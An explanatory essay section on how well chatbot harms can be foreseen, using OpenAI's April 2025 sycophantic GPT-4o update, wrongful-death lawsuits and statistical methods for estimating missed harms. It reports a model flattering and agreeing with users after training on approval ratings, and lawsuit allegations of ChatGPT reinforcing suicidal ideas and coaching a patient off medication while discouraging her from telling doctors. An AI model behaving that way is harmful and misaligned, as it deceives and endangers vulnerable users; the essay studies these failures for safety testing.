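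*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to this kind of check. It applies the same labels to 1,901 AI incidents and to passages in which companies disclose risks, so the two can be compared. But a match would not necessarily show that a company foresaw the harm. A passage counts if it names a harm that AI "could cause or has caused", and a company can easily disclose a risk after reading about it in the news.

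### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Real releases also provide evidence. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

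OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Developers improve a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more of the high-scoring kind. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of scores, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main scoring signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

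Before release, the results looked like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Test for sycophancy | none existed |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. When good metrics conflicted with testers' unease, staff relied on the metrics.

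OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Staff had discussed it for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. Other staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, though their work was not yet part of the checks before release. The main failure was in measuring these risks. OpenAI then failed to prioritize the one warning it received, giving it less weight than a score because it was a subjective impression.

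The trial with users was also a poor check on this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval naturally did well.

An analyst using STPA might have caught this by asking what happens when feedback from users is misleading. The accident resembles the ones that led Leveson to develop the method, because the parts failed only in combination. But the analyst would also have needed to know what people were using ChatGPT for. OpenAI had already listed the hazard, but it wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier.

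OpenAI has since committed to treating personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said that it was adding tests for sycophancy and that it could not predict every issue.

### Deaths and delusions in the lawsuits

Lawsuits against OpenAI describe much worse outcomes than flattery, but they are difficult evidence because a complaint presents one side's account and is written to win.

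Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents, Matt and Maria, took OpenAI to court in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. Litigants as well as engineers therefore dispute what a developer could have foreseen. In November 2025, lawyers filed more suits, saying their clients had first used ChatGPT for help with things like schoolwork, recipes and writing.

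The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, describe a similar change of use in a lawsuit over his death. He died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and they sued in October. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. The family alleges that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death, and that it alerted nobody when he asked directly about ending his life. They also say that police investigators named the conversations as a contributing factor, but no court has adopted that account of the investigation.

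Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two more suits the same day (summarised in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). In them, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused "AI-induced psychosis", which is not a formal medical diagnosis.

The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, has more evidence from outside the complaint. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner found that the cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents' suit alleges that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her off her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that *The New York Times* reviewed her chats and found that she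 had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. The medical examiner's finding does not establish whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

Her parents filed the suit on 27 October 2026. At the time of the first reports, no court had ruled on the allegations and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. The company called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. The suit joined a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o's behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

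Causation will be hard to settle in many of these cases, but engineers can study whether the hazards were foreseen without waiting for the verdicts. Each complaint describes a hazard, such as a chatbot helping someone give up essential medicine, and anyone can check whether earlier hazard lists included it.

### What a list from 2021 contained

The obvious list to check is the 21 risks behind the six categories, described in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) collected these risks from research in several fields, civil society reports and the news. They finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Most entries include an invented exchange between a user and a chatbot. Each entry is marked "observed" if the harm had already occurred, or "anticipated" if more work was needed to find out how likely it was and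 in what circumstances.

| Later harm, proven or alleged | Nearest entry in 2021 | Status in 2021 | Missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that claim to be therapists | over-reliance on human-like chatbots | anticipated | very little |
| Encouragement of suicide | false or poor information, e.g. in medicine | observed | long conversations |
| Dangerous advice about a prescribed drug | false or poor information, e.g. in medicine | observed | weeks of coaching, secrecy from doctors |
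| Reinforcement of delusions | over-reliance on human-like chatbots | anticipated | delusions |
| Sycophancy | harmful stereotypes | observed | agreement about anything else |

The entry on over-reliance contains an accurate forecast. In its invented exchange, an anxious and unhappy user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. Four years later, researchers told FDA's advisers that many real chatbots were making false claims of this kind. But the entry's example of psychological harm is a user's disappointment at finding the chatbot unsuitable, which would not have led readers to prepare for psychosis.

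A chatbot had already encouraged suicide before Weidinger and colleagues wrote their list. In 2020, medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". Weidinger and colleagues recorded this as a case of bad medical information. A developer who took the entry seriously would test how a chatbot answers direct questions about suicide, and OpenAI was doing so by 2025. Such a test would miss the kind of conversation described in the lawsuits, which becomes dangerous over weeks or months.

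The list has no separate entry for sycophancy. It mentions chatbots that agree when a user brings up a harmful stereotype, which is a small part of the problem. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that if developers optimise chatbots for the same measures as recommender systems, users may spend their time badly and feel worse for it. That is quite close to what the thumbs-up ratings did in April 2025, although the warning is an aside in an entry about manipulation and privacy.

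Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they had probably missed risks that only time would reveal, and they deliberately left out risks that depend on specific applications. Their categories have held up well, but they could not specify the circumstances in which the harms would occur, which a developer needed to know to write a test.

### Two official lists

The *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary companion to NIST's risk framework, lists 12 risks. One of them, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it. NIST, a US government agency, had therefore named the problem in July 2024, nine months before the sycophantic update. It left out speculative risks and listed only those for which it saw existing evidence. Most of its suggestions for handling the unexpected are under incident response, where it advises organisations to have procedures for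 detecting unanticipated uses and to revise their policies when new uses appear.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) requires companies to identify risks before release, but it applies only to companies that sign it and only to their models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible systemic risks, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their testing must include some open-ended searching for unexpected behaviour.

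The code requires a search for unlisted risks, whereas NIST mostly advises organisations to be ready when one appears. But a chatbot deepening one person's delusion does not fit well within the code's definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A signatory would have to identify this harm itself, as a risk to public health, and decide that it happened on a large enough scale to be systemic. A company that preferred to leave it out could make a reasonable argument for doing so. Under either document, the company also decides when it has searched enough.

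### Hindsight and famous cases

On this evidence, people can foresee the kinds of harm a chatbot may cause much better than the circumstances in which it will cause them. In both the April update and the lawsuits, someone had listed the general danger months or years earlier. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, and if the lawsuits are right, its safeguards were inadequate for conversations that lasted months. More brainstorming would have done little to fix either problem. This partly supports Hong and colleagues, but a harm can be foreseeable in their sense without being on a list that a tester could use.

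Even this conclusion is tentative, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. With 21 broad risks to choose from, a motivated reader can find a match for almost any later harm. A fairer test is whether someone in 2021 could have worked out from an entry what to try. For example, few testers who read "over-reliance" would have thought to spend three months discussing philosophy while posing as a 15-year-old.

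The testers' remark that the April update felt "slightly off" also looks more significant now than it could have at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not published what testers thought of the others. If they had been uneasy about most of them, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem, and ignoring it would have been a more reasonable mistake.

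The cases are also a biased sample, because deaths and public reversals make news. Harms that a developer foresees and prevents usually get no coverage, so the famous cases make foresight look worse than it is. Harms that nobody has noticed are also missing, which makes foresight look better than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A better test would begin with the forecasts and follow all of them, whether or not they became famous. The 2021 list would be a good place to start. In its last three areas, Weidinger and colleagues marked eight of the 11 risks as anticipated, including personalised scams, automated censorship and damage to the livelihoods of artists. Researchers could agree on what would count as each of the eight coming true, and then look for evidence.

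## How can anyone estimate the harms that have been missed?

Nobody can try every prompt, so every search for harms has to stop at some point. A team doing STPA stops when its table is full, and testers often stop when new tests mostly turn up old problems. A developer can't tell from either stopping point how much harm the search missed. People who favour learning from real use suspect that it missed a lot, while those who favour limiting what the chatbot is used for want to make the search small enough to finish.

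Carmakers face the same problem and have a standard for it from ISO, the international body for industrial standards. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from driver assistance and automated driving when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera might fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers evaluate the risk and change the car's functions until it is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, testers vary the conditions, at random or systematically, to find as many as they can. Each one they find moves to the known group. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer,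 Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the manufacturer must then show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is acceptable. This risk depends on how many of these scenarios there are, how common they are and how severe they are.

The standard gives less help with producing that evidence. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how completely the tests cover the real world. The researchers reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. Chatbot developers have an even harder job, because the standard does not cover deliberate abuse, and people often abuse chatbots.

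Statisticians have nevertheless found ways to put a number on what a search has missed, several of them in work on codebreaking and wildlife.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no harm in any of them. If each conversation has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/10,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* harmless tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is therefore about

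3/*n*.

Here the limit is 0.03 per cent, so the tests cannot rule out 300 harmful conversations per million, though the true number may be zero.

To show that harm occurs in fewer than one in a billion conversations, a developer would need three billion harmless ones. At one conversation per user per week, ChatGPT's users would produce that many in two and a half weeks, but only after the product had been released.

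The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, that they are independent, and that somebody recognises every harm. Automated auditing easily breaks the assumption of independence. If the 10,000 conversations consist of 2,000 scenarios in five versions each, and the versions nearly always turn out alike, they give little more information than 2,000 independent tests. The limit then rises to about 0.15 per cent.

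If testers find one harm in 10,000 conversations, the limit rises to about 0.047 per cent. If the developers fix the fault and want to report 10,000 conversations with no harms found, they need 10,000 new ones, because the old ones were with a different version of the chatbot.

### Harms that turn up only once

Most large test programmes do find harms, and testers sort them into types. Suppose the 10,000 conversations contain 40 types of harm, 12 of which appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next conversation will show a type nobody has seen yet. With *f*₁ as the number of types that appeared once, it is

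*f*₁/*n* = 12/10,000 = 0.12 per cent.

To see why, suppose someone has read all but one of the 10,000 conversations, and the unread one was chosen at random. It would show them a new type of harm only if that type appeared nowhere else, which is true of 12 conversations. The chance of that is 12 in 10,000, and it should be about the same for the 10,001st conversation.

In a million further conversations, about 1,200 would involve types of harm that the tests missed. The number of missed types could be smaller, because one common type, such as crash diets for people with eating disorders, could account for a hundred or more of these conversations.

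Like the rule of three, Good-Turing assumes that the conversations are independent and typical of real use. It also needs reviewers who can tell whether two harms are of the same type. It does not give the number of types still to find. For that, the statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that also uses *f*₂, the number of types that appeared exactly twice. With *S* types seen so far and *f*₂ = 6, the total is at least

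*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52,

so at least 12 types remain unseen. If all types were equally rare and each turned up λ times on average, the numbers of types seen never, once and twice would be in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives the first, which is the number unseen. If some types are much rarer than others, more of them stay unseen than the formula gives, which makes 52 a lower bound. There could be a thousand further types that each occur once in a billion conversations, and the tests would contain no trace of them.

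The total is not a forecast of what the next few tests will find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) applies several estimators to 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question. Chao's estimate was too high as a forecast of how many new meanings would appear in a limited number of further answers, because it covers every meaning that could ever appear.

### Residual risk in software testing

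Software engineers have tried both estimates on *fuzzing*, in which a program sends another program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each path through the code as a species and ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used library for reading JPEG images. The first day went like this:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
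|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The fuzzer found no crashes. Any later crash would have to be on a new path, so Böhme treats the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a crash. Between 12 and 24 hours, the chance of finding anything new fell by almost 90 per cent, but an engineer who judged by the time since the last discovery would have thought the search was going better at 24 hours.

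Chao's formula did less well. It gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths from the counts after 12 hours and about 5,200 from those after 24 hours. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The supposed lower bound was therefore probably much too high at 12 hours and certainly too low at 24. The formula gives a lower bound only on average, and this fuzzer's inputs are not a random sample because it chooses new ones partly based on the results of earlier ones.

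Böhme's estimates cover only the inputs this fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to attackers, provided their resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's. The equivalent condition for a chatbot is that real users are no more inventive than the testers, which is unlikely with a billion users.

### The overlap between two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. Two teams of hazard analysts can use the same method, called capture and recapture, before a chatbot has had any conversations at all. Suppose one team finds 50 hazards, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The other team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the hazards there are, the total is

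(50 × 40)/20 = 100.

Together the teams found 70 different hazards, so both missed 30.

This works only if one team is no more likely to find a hazard that the other team found than one that the other team missed. Analysts who have read the same papers and news stories rarely meet that condition, and the more they overlook the same hazards, the more complete their lists appear. Suppose a chatbot has 200 hazards, and each team has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of the 60 obvious ones and a 2 per cent chance of finding each of the 140 obscure ones. Each team would find about 45 hazards, and about 29 would be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of roughly 70.

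Errors in matching, by contrast, usually raise the estimate. If the teams word their entries differently and a reviewer notices only 10 of the 20 shared hazards, the estimated total doubles to 200.

None of the hazard analyses of AI products described earlier, by Hong and colleagues, Khlaaf and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues, and Carlucci and colleagues, had independent teams analyse the same product and compare lists, so there is no figure from them for agreement between independent analysts of a general-purpose chatbot. The nearest measurement is Tetteh and colleagues' comparison of different language models, whose result depended heavily on the matching method. Buçinca and colleagues found that crowdworkers and GPT-3 listed different types of harm, which is weak evidence that independent lists may overlap rather little. If they do, each list misses many harms.

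A company could make its own estimate of missed harms by having a second team repeat the analysis of one use of a chatbot, such as diet advice. At the pace of the PHASE image-generator study, the second team could finish in a few days.

### Forecasting rare replies

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring a prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, even if the model gives none in the test. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If the model refuses a prompt 9,999 times in 10,000 and gives a harmful reply once, the elicitation probability is one in 10,000. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the riskiest of them to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

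Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that −ln(−ln *p*) rises in a straight line as ln *n* grows, which means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in *n*. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives these figures for the riskiest prompt in 100 and in 1,000:

| Riskiest prompt in | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful reply | |
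|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 | forecast |

Each value of −ln *p* is three quarters of the one above it. The testers would almost certainly have seen no harmful reply, yet they can forecast that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include one that gets a harmful reply about once in 850 attempts. (In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.)

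Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on prompts, written by a language model, that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. Across these settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the share was 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28 per cent of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Only 34 per cent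 of the forecasts erred in the dangerous direction, by being too low.

For most of this work, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword, whatever the rest of the wording. In 75 per cent of cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would get a harmful reply more than half the time.

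In all these tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts under a similar condition, using 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast risks in the other 70 per cent. The set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split probably put versions of almost every request in both parts. A company forecasting from a beta test would not have that advantage.

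In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) had worse results with toxic prompts from real users. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They show that chance errors tend to raise the forecast, but that it falls when the test misses a rare kind of prompt. They propose training models to make their worst behaviour easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a game about a secret password and a grid with traps, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

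These forecasts work only for behaviours that someone has already named. A developer can use them to estimate how often a chatbot will explain how to make chlorine gas, but not to discover harms nobody has listed.

### Rules for stopping

A common informal rule is to stop when another round of work adds nothing new. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a study of models that help to analyse security threats, applies this rule to a fixed set of failures. People draft a list of failure types, a model assigns each remaining case to one of these types or to "other", and people add new types until none appear. The rule is sensible for sorting cases that have already been collected, but it is a poor way to decide when to stop looking for more. If one conversation in 200 would show a new type of harm, a round of 200 conversations would still add nothing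 new 37 per cent of the time.

A developer could instead decide beforehand to stop testing once the estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new type falls below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests that certifiers set different thresholds for different levels of allowed risk. But the estimate fluctuates by chance, so a developer who checks it after every conversation and stops at the first value below the threshold will tend to stop too early.

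Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a rule for when to stop testing that developers can check as often as they like. It works like a gambler's bet that the chance of a new type is below 0.1 per cent. The gambler gains a little money after each conversation without a new type and loses a large part of her money when one appears. If the chance is 0.1 per cent or more, she cannot expect to profit, and the probability that she ever multiplies her money by 20 is at most 5 per cent. If her money does grow 20-fold, the developer can stop testing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 0.1 per cent.

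With the largest possible bets, she would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a new type, because 1.001³⁰⁰⁰ is about 20. This matches the rule of three. The chance of a new type falls as testers find more types, so Li and colleagues spread the money over bets of many sizes and starting times. Their rule therefore needs a longer run. On records of real coding agents, the rule gave a tighter limit than a Good-Turing calculation that did not allow for repeated checks.

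The rule gives a rude remark the same weight as advice to take a fatal dose. A developer could apply it separately to severe harms, with a stricter threshold, but would then need far more conversations.

### Errors that make the estimates too low

Tests that do not resemble real use can undermine everything here except capture and recapture, which needs no tests. Suppose all 10,000 harmless tests were short, while 1 per cent of real conversations go on for months and 5 per cent of those cause harm. The real rate is 0.05 per cent, well above the rule of three's limit of 0.03. Good-Turing and Chao's formula would miss the same harms, because a type that cannot occur in the tests cannot turn up once or twice in them. (Red teaming can have the opposite effect on estimated rates, since its prompts are nastier than most people's.)

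*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and even for this single behaviour the estimates vary substantially with the set of prompts. Li and colleagues extend their rule to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, but no adjustment can correctly weight a kind of conversation that is absent from the tests. A company can replay requests from past users, as Li and colleagues suggest, though a user's later messages would have depended on the replies.

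Good-Turing and Chao's formula also depend on how reviewers group the harms. If a reviewer decides that nine of the 12 harms seen once are cases of "bad health advice", a type already on the list, the estimated chance of a new type drops from 0.12 to 0.03 per cent. Chao's total falls from 52 to about 32, although the conversations are the same. Broad types therefore make a search look more complete. Li and colleagues allow a more useful definition, which counts a failure as new if the existing safeguards would not deal with it. Someone still has to judge what the safeguards would do, but the count then measures the work left to do.

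Model updates make all these estimates out of date, because the estimates describe only the version that the testers used. If the next version brings new harms, the estimates will be too low for it. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, a company that tested each version properly would have to start again about every ten weeks.

No statistical method can correct for a harm that nobody recognises. Reviewers with no criterion for sycophancy could have read 10,000 replies from the April 2025 version of ChatGPT and recorded no harm. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.03 per cent, however common the sycophancy was. Good-Turing and Chao's formula would have had no recorded harms to count, and two teams who thought flattery harmless would both have left it off their lists. Extra reviewers help only if some of them recognise harms that the others miss.

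Chatbot companies could borrow another practice from ISO 21448, which requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this monitoring includes checking how accurate the estimate of remaining risk was. If a company expected 1,200 conversations per million to involve new types of harm but found 5,000, it would learn that its tests were a poor sample of real use. If it found only 800, either its tests were better than it thought or its reviewers were missing some harms.
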